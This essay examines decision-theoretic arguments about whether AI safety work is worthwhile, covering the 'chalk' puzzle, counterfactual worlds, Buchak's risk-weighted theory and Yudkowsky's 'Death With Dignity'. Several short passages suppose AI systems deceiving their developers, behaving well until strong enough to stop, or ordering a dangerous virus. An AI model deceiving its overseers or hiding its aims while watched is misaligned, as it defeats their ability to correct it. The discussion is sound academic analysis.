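If failure is certain, safety work might be worse than useless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, ask us to imagine watching a rock climber who is sure to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher. We shouldn't give it to her, because a fall now will break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. They think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

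1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

The argument concludes that we shouldn't provide safety measures. The paper presents it as a puzzle, a plausible argument for a conclusion that is hard to believe, and invites readers to find the false premise. The paper exempts ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous.

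Optimists reject premise 1 because safety might improve until no failure occurs. The paper responds by pointing to the bottlenecks, the Perfection Barrier and the fluctuating balance between danger and safety. Making safety nearly perfect requires ever greater precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage.

Others propose limiting the damage a failing system can do. Cappelen and colleagues say that such measures face the same obstacles, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. They concede that a measure that both makes failure less likely and limits the damage could be a good idea, even if the failure came at a more dangerous point. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, which could justify them even if she fell from higher up.

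A third group of critics think we shouldn't look only at the first failure. The paper gives them a good example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. Likewise, if the worst AI catastrophe is coming anyway, we should at least prevent the smaller ones on the way. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure it is coming, since a superintelligent system might ignore us, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. They also suggest that AI that looks safe could attract more money and bring the worst catastrophe sooner. They admit that the case is complicated.

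That reply is hard to reconcile with premise 1. The paper counts any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths as a "failure". AI may well be nearly certain to cause such an event eventually, but this is very different from the certainty of extinction, which the paper calls implausible. And if people might prevent the largest catastrophe after a small disaster, we need a reason to think that they couldn't prevent it through safety work.

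A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a small failure is possible now and one *k* times as bad is possible later. Safety work prevents the small failure, and it also prevents the large one with probability *q*. Without safety work the small failure happens, and it shocks people into preventing the large one with probability *s*. The expected damage, measured in small failures, is

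with safety work: (1 − *q*) × *k*

without it: 1 + (1 − *s*) × *k*.

Safety work is worse only if *s* is greater than *q* + 1/*k*. If the small failure kills 10,000 people and the large one kills eight billion, 1/*k* is about one in a million, so the result depends almost entirely on whether a disaster is more likely than safety work to prevent extinction. The climber story treats the later failure as certain despite safety work, which sets *q* to zero. Safety work then comes out worse even if there is only a minute chance that a disaster would prompt people to prevent extinction.

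The paper does argue for its first premise in its reply to the optimists, but it argues for a weaker claim than the story requires. Bottlenecks and fluctuations make it plausible that some serious failure will happen over a long period. They don't show that safety work has no chance of preventing the worst failure, or even that it has less chance of doing so than a disaster would.

*AI Survival Stories* contains a more careful version. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restrains the developers, and a later system destroys humanity. The paper concludes that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, since it makes a ban less likely, but grants that this downside is hard to estimate and may be negligible for any given accident.

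Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept that this could happen but give several reasons to think that *s* is low. The companies that profit from AI could describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and after a very large one it might be too late to act. Dangerous systems might also behave well until they are strong enough not to need to, in which case there would be no warning. Preventing minor accidents also teaches people how to prevent major ones, which raises *q*. They doubt that it is permissible to knowingly expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come. In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they don't support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident occurs.

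That plan doesn't require anyone to withhold safety measures, because a near miss can also serve as a warning. The agent swarm's cyberattacks in 2026 helped prompt Amodei's call for a slowdown without anyone having to let 10,000 people die. But no ban followed, so the episode is only modest evidence that warnings work.

Premise 3 is true of some safety work. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training on human ratings helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, and the money from sales pays for more powerful systems. One reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper admitted that their own alignment proposals were open to this criticism. The same reader pointed out that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising method of alignment, in which case they would build more powerful systems even without the safety work.

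Another reader objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure many pessimists propose, which is to stop making AI more powerful. Premise 3 doesn't hold for a halt, because AI that nobody makes more powerful can't fail at a higher level of power. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this, listing a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. Someone who believed every premise could still usefully push for a halt while AI is too weak for its failures to be catastrophic.

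## Counting only the worlds where an action changes the outcome

Someone partly convinced by the arguments for fatalism might think that competition makes catastrophe unavoidable in many possible futures, that humanity survives without her help in many others, and that her work matters only in the few that remain. Under expected-value reasoning, she should choose by looking at those few, because the other futures add the same amount to the expected value of each option and cancel out when she compares options.

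Call each complete way things might be, including how the outcome depends on what she does, a world. Let P(*w*) be the probability of world *w*, and V(*w*, *A*) the value of the result if she does *A* there. Subtracting the expected value of *B* from that of *A* gives

EV(*A*) − EV(*B*) = sum over all *w* of P(*w*) × [V(*w*, *A*) − V(*w*, *B*)].

If *A* and *B* have equally good results in some world, the bracket is zero there, so that world doesn't affect the comparison, no matter how likely, good or terrible it is.

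The researcher from the earlier tables thought that humanity was safe anyway with probability 0.68, saved by her effort with probability 0.02 and lost anyway with probability 0.30. Working cost her 1 in every case, so the difference between working and resting is

0.68 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 + 0.30 × (−1) = 1.

The worlds she can't affect still matter to her decision, because the work uses resources in every world but brings a benefit in only 2% of them.

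She can, however, ignore the effort involved when she compares two projects that are equally demanding. Suppose better testing would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in one kind of world, which she thinks is 10% likely. Better security against theft would raise it by 4 points in another kind, which she thinks is 20% likely. Neither project makes a difference in the remaining 70%. Testing adds 1 point overall and security adds 0.8, so she should choose testing, whether the remaining worlds are safe or doomed. She doesn't even need to know how common those worlds are. If they made up 97% and the other two kinds shrank to 1% and 2%, testing would still add more, 0.1 points compared with 0.08.

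So she may choose as if she were in one of the two kinds of world she can affect, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. But this is only a shortcut for choosing between the projects, and she should still believe there is a 70% chance that neither will help. If she forgot this, she would think that testing adds 3.3 points instead of 1, and might give up too much for it. In the 97% case, she would overvalue it 33-fold. She would also make bad forecasts, and bad decisions about other things that depend on how the future goes, such as whether to save for old age.

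### The sure-thing principle

Cancelling worlds in this way relies on an assumption that the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954 and called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a story, retold in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016), about a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance".

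The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that when we compare two acts, we can ignore the states of the world in which they have the same result. Suppose I prefer one picnic spot to another, and both would be equally miserable in the rain. Learning that the rain would be heavier than I thought shouldn't change my preference, as long as it would be equally heavy at both.

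These look like different ideas. Savage didn't make the businessman's principle an axiom, but he used it to motivate several axioms, including the rule about cancelling. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) proves that this rule is equivalent to a form of the businessman's case-by-case reasoning, for anyone who can rank all the options without going round in a circle. So if such a person rejects cancelling, they must also reject some reasoning of the kind that seemed obvious in the story.

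Like the lazy argument, the businessman's reasoning fails if his choice affects the event. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the election is for mayor and buying the property would help the Democrat win, which could leave the businessman worse off than if he hadn't bought it. Pearl therefore requires that the choice not change the event's probability. The formula above meets this condition because each world already includes how the outcome depends on the act.

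### Votes that break a tie

Voting is a familiar use of the formula. With two candidates, one more vote can change the winner only in worlds where the other voters are evenly split, or one vote apart if a coin toss settles ties. Apart from the trouble of voting, the value of your vote is therefore roughly the chance of a tie multiplied by how much better one candidate is than the other.

Suppose the better candidate would be worth £100 to each of 50 million people, and the chance of a tie is one in a million. A vote for her has an expected value of £5,000 to the country, but only a hundredth of a penny to the voter. Voting isn't worth the bus fare if you care only about your own share, but you have a good reason to go if you care about everyone's. So knowing that your vote will almost certainly change nothing isn't enough to decide whether to cast it.

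The chance of a tie depends heavily on how close the contest is. If 100 other people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either candidate, they split evenly about 8% of the time. If each instead has a 60% chance of choosing one particular candidate, that falls to 1%, and it falls much more sharply in a large electorate. One person's vote is therefore most likely to change the outcome in a close contest. Safety work may likewise do most of its good in worlds where humanity would otherwise narrowly fail.

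### When being decisive is evidence

The worlds where a person's action changes the outcome may differ from the rest, and she has to take that into account. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) showed that this can make it rational for her to vote for a candidate she thinks is worse, or not to vote at all. They were trying to explain why people at the polls leave parts of the ballot blank. In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for a governor but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution, although the amendment came first on the ballot. The trouble of getting to the polls can't explain the gap, because the people who skipped the amendment were already there.

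In their model, some voters know which option is better and others don't. In a committee of three, for example, all the members want the better of two policies, the status quo and an alternative. One member knows which is better and votes for it. You and the third member know only that the status quo has a 90% chance of being better. A coin toss settles ties. The table gives the chance that the committee chooses the better policy.

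| The other uninformed member | You vote for the status quo | You vote for the alternative | You abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| votes for the status quo | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| votes for the alternative | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| abstains | 95% | 55% | 100% |

Suppose the other uninformed member votes for the status quo. If the expert does too, the status quo wins whatever you do. Your vote matters only if the expert votes for the alternative, which happens only when the alternative is better. So you should vote for the alternative, even though you are 90% confident that it is worse. But if your uninformed colleague reasons the same way and you both vote for the alternative, you outvote the expert whenever the status quo is better, and the committee is right only 10% of the time. If you both abstain, the expert decides and is always right.

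Bidders at an auction face the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If several companies estimate the value of an oil field and each bids its own estimate, the company with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. Each company should therefore assume that its estimate is the highest, and bid less than that estimate.

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* reports that people in an experiment behaved much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, adjusting their votes as if they understood the curse. The effect doesn't require complete ignorance. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, a later model, everyone has at least a slight reason to favour one side, but many people with weak evidence still abstain. They do so because the other voters are more likely to be right than wrong, so an extra vote tends to be decisive when it is mistaken.

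This is consistent with the cancellation formula, as long as the probability you use is that the alternative is better and your vote decides the matter, both together. You can't get that probability by multiplying your general estimate that the alternative is better by the chance of a tie.

A tester looking for flaws in an AI system can make the same mistake. Suppose a dangerous flaw is obvious with probability 90% and subtle with probability 10%. Other testers will miss an obvious flaw 1% of the time and a subtle one 80% of the time. Her work matters only if they miss the flaw. The chance that the flaw is obvious and they miss it is 0.9%, while the chance that it is subtle and they miss it is 8%. So in the cases where her work matters, the flaw is subtle about 90% of the time, and she should look for subtle flaws unless they are very much harder for her to find.

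It is less clear whether people who know little about AI should abstain from decisions about it. Abstaining worked on the committee because the expert shared everyone's aims. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also consider partisans, who vote for the same side whatever the facts are. If one side has more partisans, uninformed voters in a large election do better if enough of them vote for the other side to cancel the difference, so that the informed voters decide the result. Companies with money at stake could act as partisans in a dispute over an AI law. A legislator who suspects this has a reason not to leave the question to the industry's experts, though to offset their bias she would need to know its direction and size.

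### Endgame stories

To apply the formula to her own work, a person has to say how that work could change the outcome. Some people in AI safety do this by writing an endgame story. They assume that a catastrophe would happen by default and that some act of theirs would avert it, then describe the chain of events that leads from their act to averting the catastrophe. It helps to work backwards from the end, because almost every project starts with reading, talking to experts and recruiting people, and a plan that covers only those steps gives little idea of how it would prevent a catastrophe.

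Suppose the catastrophe begins when a company releases an unsafe AI system. An act could have prevented it by changing the system, the people who decided to release it, or the world they released it into. The company might have used a new monitoring method to discover that the system was deceiving its developers. A treaty might have forbidden the release, or the person with the deciding vote might have been more cautious. If the system was going to order a dangerous virus by mail, tighter rules for companies that make DNA might have stopped it. An act that only delayed the catastrophe by a few months would also count if it gave others time to find a more lasting remedy.

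Here is one such story with invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- A company is about to release a system that would cause a catastrophe (30%).
- The researcher has developed a test that can detect the flaw (20%).
- The company runs the test (25%).
- It cancels the release because of the result (40%).
- Nobody else would have stopped the release in time (50%).

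Multiplying these gives 0.3%. That chance is tiny, but it is worth 0.3 on the earlier scale, where humanity's survival is worth 100, before she subtracts the value of what she gives up to do the work. She can add the chances from other stories if they don't overlap. Writing the steps down may also change what she does next. If a few months of talking to the company would raise the chance that it runs the test from 25% to 50%, that would double the project's value, and she might struggle to achieve as much by improving the test.

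However, endgame stories are biased toward seeking power, because the easiest way to imagine one person averting a catastrophe is to give that person a great deal of it. In the simplest stories, she runs the leading AI company or builds a safer one that overtakes it. If many people act on such stories, their competition for power adds to the race they want to stop. A person might do more good in expectation by helping with a hundred other people's projects, even though her help would be decisive in hardly any of them and wouldn't fit an endgame story.

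A reader of *Which World Gets Saved*, an essay discussed below, found "something a bit fishy" about imagining exactly the worlds where one's contribution is pivotal. One problem may be that people imagine their contribution making things better. The formula also includes worlds where the test misses the flaw and reassures a company that would otherwise have waited, and those count against the project.

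### What the saved worlds are like

The value of averting a catastrophe depends on what comes afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million human lives, because the future could contain so many people. Calculations like this usually multiply the reduction in risk by the value of an average future. In *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that the futures we save by averting a particular risk may be worse than average.

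His example is about human nature. Violence may continue to decline until people live in peace, or people may always be prone to terrible wars. An asteroid is equally likely to destroy either kind of world, so deflecting one saves an average world. But a world war is more likely in the violent kind, so preventing one mostly saves violent worlds. If a violent future would be bad enough, the war acts like an electrical fuse, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn".

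Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being peaceful, with a value of 100, and a 40% chance of being violent, with a value of −50, where extinction is 0. An asteroid is equally likely in both, so a world saved from one is worth 40 on average. If a war that ends civilisation would occur in 1% of peaceful worlds and 30% of violent ones, about 95% of the worlds saved from war are violent, and their average value is −43. Saving a world from war is also worth less when the violent future is better than extinction. If that future is worth +20, a world saved from an asteroid is worth 68 on average and one saved from war about 24, so preventing war is worthwhile but has about a third of the value.

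Several readers of *Which World Gets Saved* thought a near miss is weaker evidence than this. A nuclear war could start by accident, which would show little about human nature. Even if one leader was about to start a war deliberately, other people might behave differently, or the same people might in other circumstances. Another reader thought we can judge the long-run future mostly from general considerations, such as that people usually seek what makes them happy. Trammell agreed that a full analysis might support the simple advice to minimise the risk of extinction, but thought people should do the analysis first unless doom is very near.

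For AI, the relevant difference may be between careful and reckless civilisations. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely, and that without safety work AI would destroy 5% of the careful ones and 55% of the reckless ones. Suppose also that a careful civilisation's future is worth 100, while a reckless one's is worth 40 because it will soon face other dangers. The average future is then worth 70. If safety work prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds, 92% of the civilisations it saves are reckless, and the average future it saves is worth only 45.

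But the work probably succeeds more often where people listen to it. If it prevents half of the catastrophes in careful civilisations and a tenth of those in reckless ones, 31% of the saved civilisations are careful, and a saved civilisation is worth about 59 on average. Trammell raised this as an open question about any effort that acts on the early causes of catastrophe, for example by making people more cooperative. If the effort works only because people became more cooperative, its success is some evidence that the world it saves is a good one.

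*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* takes this line of thought much further, arguing that preventing extinction mostly moves probability to neighbouring worlds, which are only slightly better than the ones where humans die out soon. That would be right if people who narrowly avoid one disaster usually meet another, but not if AI is dangerous for a limited period and much safer afterwards, a possibility the paper gives no particular reason to reject. Either way, Trammell's point is about how much to value success. If a saved future is worth 45 instead of 70, safety work is about a third less valuable, a much smaller change than most disagreements about whether the work will succeed would make.

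### Why hopeless worlds might not cancel

Everything so far assumes that a rational person maximises expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that she has to. In Buchak's theory, a person who faces a gamble between a good result and a bad one may value it at

bad + *r*(*p*) × (good − bad),

where *p* is the probability of the good result and *r* is a function that describes her attitude to risk. (With more than two results, she starts from the worst one and adds each further improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well.) If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is just expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is averse to risk, since a 50% chance of something good counts for only a quarter of its value.

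With this second function, raising the chance of survival from 68% to 70% counts as 0.70² − 0.68² = 0.0276. Raising it from 1% to 3% counts as 0.0008, about a thirty-fifth as much, although both are gains of two percentage points. The researcher values survival at 100 and loses 1 by working, so the advantage of working over resting is as follows.

| Survival if she rests | Survival if she works | By expected value | By risk-weighted value |
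|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 70% | +1 | +1.76 |
| 1% | 3% | +1 | −0.92 |

In both rows, her effort saves 2% of the worlds and has no effect on the other 98%. The rows differ only in how those 98% divide between safety and doom. That division doesn't affect expected value, but it reverses the advice for a person who weighs risk in this way. She should rest if she is very pessimistic, but if she is optimistic she has even more reason to work than an expected-value maximiser would. This is the best support that decision theory gives to someone who despairs because the odds are poor. Even so, the pessimist in this example isn't a fatalist, since she agrees that her work would triple the chance of survival.

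The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the case for Buchak's theory with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. The first can't stand more than one cup. The second would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected-utility theory can explain both preferences only by supposing that each drinker gets less from a second cup, which is false for the second drinker. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that to choose, you have to know how much you want each result and how likely it is, and also decide how far to give up something secure for the chance of something better. On this account, a cautious person uses the same probabilities as everyone else, so she isn't a pessimist.

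The best-known evidence that people think this way comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. His example has two choices, and each can be pictured as drawing one of 100 tickets.

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, bold | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
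| Second choice, bold | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people take the safe option in the first choice and the bold option in the second. Yet within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option you take, and without them the two choices are identical. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, but they are easy to understand. In the first choice, the bold option risks a certain fortune, whereas in the second you will probably leave with nothing anyway. Buchak's theory allows both preferences. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, the squared weights give the safe option a value of 1 and the bold option 0.99 in the first choice. In the second, they give the safe option 0.012 and the bold option 0.020.

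The same figures show what is wrong with this. Suppose that before you make the first choice, somebody offers to tell you whether your ticket is among the 89. If it is, you have your million and nothing to decide. If it isn't, you must choose between a certain million, worth 1, and ten chances in eleven of $5 million, worth 1.65 under the squared weights, so you would be bold. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to being bold in the first choice, which you value at 0.99, compared with 1 for playing safe. So you should pay a little not to be told, which is strange for a careful person, since the information is free and relevant. You would also abandon your plan to play safe if you learned by accident that your ticket was not among the 89.

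Other critics defend the orthodox theory more directly. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that it can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory can. One way is to describe the results more fully. Leaving with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just leaving with nothing, because you will regret it, so the two choices are no longer identical. But a person could excuse almost any pattern of choices by adding to the descriptions. Rachael Briggs objected that people who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable way of simplifying decisions. Buchak replied that neither critic had shown her theory to be irrational, but accepted that they had identified some of its disadvantages.

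The loss that Briggs described is serious for people working on AI. Without cancellation, the researcher can't compare working with resting until she has estimated how much of the future is safe or doomed whatever she does, and people's estimates of that range from almost nothing to near certainty. But she can still compare two safety projects without that estimate. If survival and extinction are the only results that matter and the projects are equally demanding, both theories recommend whichever raises the chance of survival more, because *p*² rises whenever *p* does. Her attitude to risk could make her give up safety work for something else, but it couldn't change which of the two projects she should choose.

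This changes if some futures would be worse than extinction. Suppose humanity's survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40, but with the squared weights it is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction, which is worth 0. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew argued that people who care most about the long-term future and are averse to risk may have to conclude that hastening extinction would be better than preventing it.

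Buchak holds that we should by default be cautious about risk when we choose for others, which makes this conclusion harder to avoid for anyone who accepts her theory. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* replies that respect for other people's risk attitudes may not apply to decisions that affect how many people will exist, because nobody has found an acceptable way to combine those attitudes across populations of different sizes. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk. It also argues that even someone strongly averse to risk might do better to reduce the chance of a terrible future directly than to prevent it by ending humanity. For AI, that could mean working to prevent not only extinction but also futures in which civilisation survives and goes badly wrong, such as a permanent dictatorship.

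## Acting when success is unlikely

A gain of two percentage points in humanity's chance of survival has the same expected value whether the chance starts at 1% or at 68%. But gaining two points may be much harder when starting from 1%. Many people who despair about AI suspect that even excellent work would leave humanity with almost no chance.

Yudkowsky described this problem in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he published in November 2017 through his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and the company's head wants to leave security until the prototype works. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be so valuable. Coral answers that effort on a project like this multiplies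 the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against success and her advice makes them five times better, they are still 200,000 to one against, and the chance of success has risen by 0.0004 percentage points.

The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to 47%. Coral thinks it makes sense to work hard on a project like that, and to give up on one that nobody can save.

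### The logistic success curve

If *p* is the chance of success, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds:

*L* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

Solving for *p* gives an S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call the logistic function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ).

The slope of this curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. A small improvement in the log odds therefore adds about 25 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 1%. The table shows the effect of doubling the odds.

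| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A researcher may not know where on the curve humanity is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that alignment is very hard, so that humanity has a 1% chance, and that it is easier, so that the chance is 50%. Work that doubles the odds in either case adds 8.8 points on average, and about 94% of that gain comes from the 50% worlds. (She would get the wrong answer if she first averaged the two chances to 25.5% and then doubled those odds, which would add 15 points.)

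Worlds where humanity has a 50% chance supply more than half of the expected gain as long as she thinks they are more than about 6% likely. But if she is 99% sure that humanity has only a 1% chance, most of the gain comes from the hard worlds because they are so much more likely.

The curve doesn't make work pointless when the chance of success is 1%. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of human survival by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Even Coral's improvement in the odds, from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, would save 32,000 lives in expectation if human survival depended on it. Her advice to give up is sensible for a drone company, because the customers can get drones from somebody else, but it doesn't apply as easily to extinction.

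### Research quality and an unknown threshold

Yudkowsky offered the curve as a common pattern and gave no data for it. In 2022 Paul Christiano suggested why it might apply to alignment. Suppose that researchers will solve alignment if the quality of their work exceeds some threshold *T*, and nobody knows exactly how good the work will turn out to be. Its quality is *m* on average, plus or minus some luck. If the luck follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped one, with somewhat fatter tails than the normal distribution) and *s* measures its spread, the chance of success is

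*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* − *T*)/*s*)),

so the log odds are (*m* − *T*) / *s*. Better research raises *m*, and each unit of improvement adds 1/*s* to the log odds wherever the threshold is.

A pessimist, who thinks *T* is far above *m*, can therefore agree with an optimist about how much a discovery helps. Christiano imagined a great success in working out what an AI model knows about the world, which might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Although the drops differ in percentage points, the odds of survival roughly double for both, from 4:1 to 9:1 for Christiano and from 1:99 to 2:98 for Yudkowsky. Another participant in the discussion compared them to plane crash survivors swimming west towards a shore at an unknown distance, who agree about how far they have swum but disagree about whether they will reach it.

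The model gets its peak in the middle from the bell shape of the distribution. A normal distribution would also put the peak at 50%, but some other distributions have no peak there. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt considered problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where we don't know even roughly how much work a solution will take. He assumed that a problem stays unsolved until people have spent a certain amount of resources on it, and that this amount is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 units as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If the threshold lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

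ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Every doubling of resources then adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the range runs from 1 to 1,000 units, that amount is 10 percentage points. The first doubling takes one unit and the last takes 500, so an extra unit helps most at the start, when the chance of success is lowest. The same is true of the Pareto distribution, which Cotton-Barratt also discusses. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, every unit adds one percentage point until the problem is solved.

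| Distribution of the threshold | One more unit when *p* is 10% | When *p* is 50% | When *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, centred on 50 units with a spread of 10 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Uniform, from 0 to 100 units | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Log-uniform, from 1 to 1,000 units | 5.9 points | 0.45 points | 0.03 points |

A low chance of success doesn't by itself show that more work would achieve little. If the chance is low because hardly anyone has tried, the next researcher may improve it more than any who come later.

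The right shape depends on what people know about the problem. The 2022 essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends something like the log-uniform model for problems we know little about, but a reader pointed out that the COVID vaccine was different. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody could vaccinate billions of people for that. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a lot. When a project has a large and obvious minimum cost, the first efforts add little by themselves, although they may attract later ones.

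The essay also argues that some problems are nearly hopeless because nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said this was why he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. In the discussion of the essay, one reader reported that MIRI saw no promising way to attack the core of the alignment problem. If MIRI is right, more of the same research might add little whatever the shape of the curve, and it might be best to look for a new approach or buy time.

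### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death With Dignity" on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard to. He thought people would struggle to stay motivated, because the chance of survival was so low that it would still round to 0% if doubled. He proposed that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in log odds of survival. Anyone who doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, however low the odds were to begin with.

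Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he was joking. A colleague at MIRI explained, with his approval, that the title and one of the closing answers were jokes but the pessimism was real. The colleague also said that 0% meant a very low chance.

The proposal isn't fatalistic, despite its name. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, because giving up wouldn't improve the log odds of survival. He admitted he was trying less hard than before. He had worked hardest, and partly burned out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where a given gain in log odds raises that chance the most.

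Log odds have the advantage that gains from separate projects add up. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects could each double the odds. The first adds only 0.1 percentage points, but if all ten go ahead, the chance reaches 51%, and the tenth adds 17 points. If someone working on one project thinks there is only a 1% chance that the other nine will happen, that 1% still adds 0.17 points to her project's expected value, more than the 0.1 points from the other 99%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity could in principle mean survival, but told people not to get their hopes up.

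However, maximising log odds as a final goal can lead to the wrong choice. One critic compared a policy that guarantees a 0.5% chance of survival with one that is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second is better, since it gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds equal those of a 0.32% chance, so a person who maximises average log odds would choose the first. She might also refuse to find out which of the second policy's two chances was real, because bad news would lower her log odds more than good news would raise them.

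Yudkowsky answered that the long-run goal is still to maximise the probability of survival, and that log odds are a guide for the short run. He compared this with a gambler who is offered a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing it all. She should refuse if she expects to be offered many more bets, because she can't take them once she is bankrupt. This is a good defence of using log odds to measure progress while there are many more chances to improve the situation. It gets weaker as the decisive moment approaches, because at that moment only the probability of survival matters.

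### "Play to your outs"

The most common complaint was about morale. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, published the same month, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that doom was very likely and that people should maximise the log odds, but he found the slogan depressing. When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives.

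Ladish took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that could still win the game for a player who is losing. Suppose defensive play would delay her defeat but give her only a 2% chance of winning, while attacking would win if she next draws one of two particular cards from the twenty left in her deck. She should attack, because that gives her a 10% chance, even though she will probably lose sooner. Ladish thought people working on AI should likewise look for whatever could still save humanity and prepare to use it.

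He believed that his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and that only the state of mind was different. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* helps explain why the state of mind seemed to matter so much. Some people can only work towards a goal they think they will probably reach. They could try to change this, which is hard, or come to believe that success is likely, which the post calls hope. Yudkowsky's solution was to change the goal to one they can reach, since almost anyone can improve the log odds of survival a little.

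If the goal changes from succeeding to having tried, however, a person can meet it with a much worse plan. One critic imagined a man whose mother is starving inside a locked vault and who is told to look for dignified attempts to open the door and not to expect much from them. He would probably do better to look for ways to get her out, while remembering that he is likely to fail.

Readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that the card game analogy is misleading. A Magic player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of humanity's outs, the ways it could survive. People may stake everything on something that isn't an out, or ruin outs they never noticed. If one of the outs is that the situation is less bad than it looks, a desperate move could itself lose the game. Another reader doubted that the advice would work for a hundred people at once, since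 they would pursue different outs and get in one another's way.

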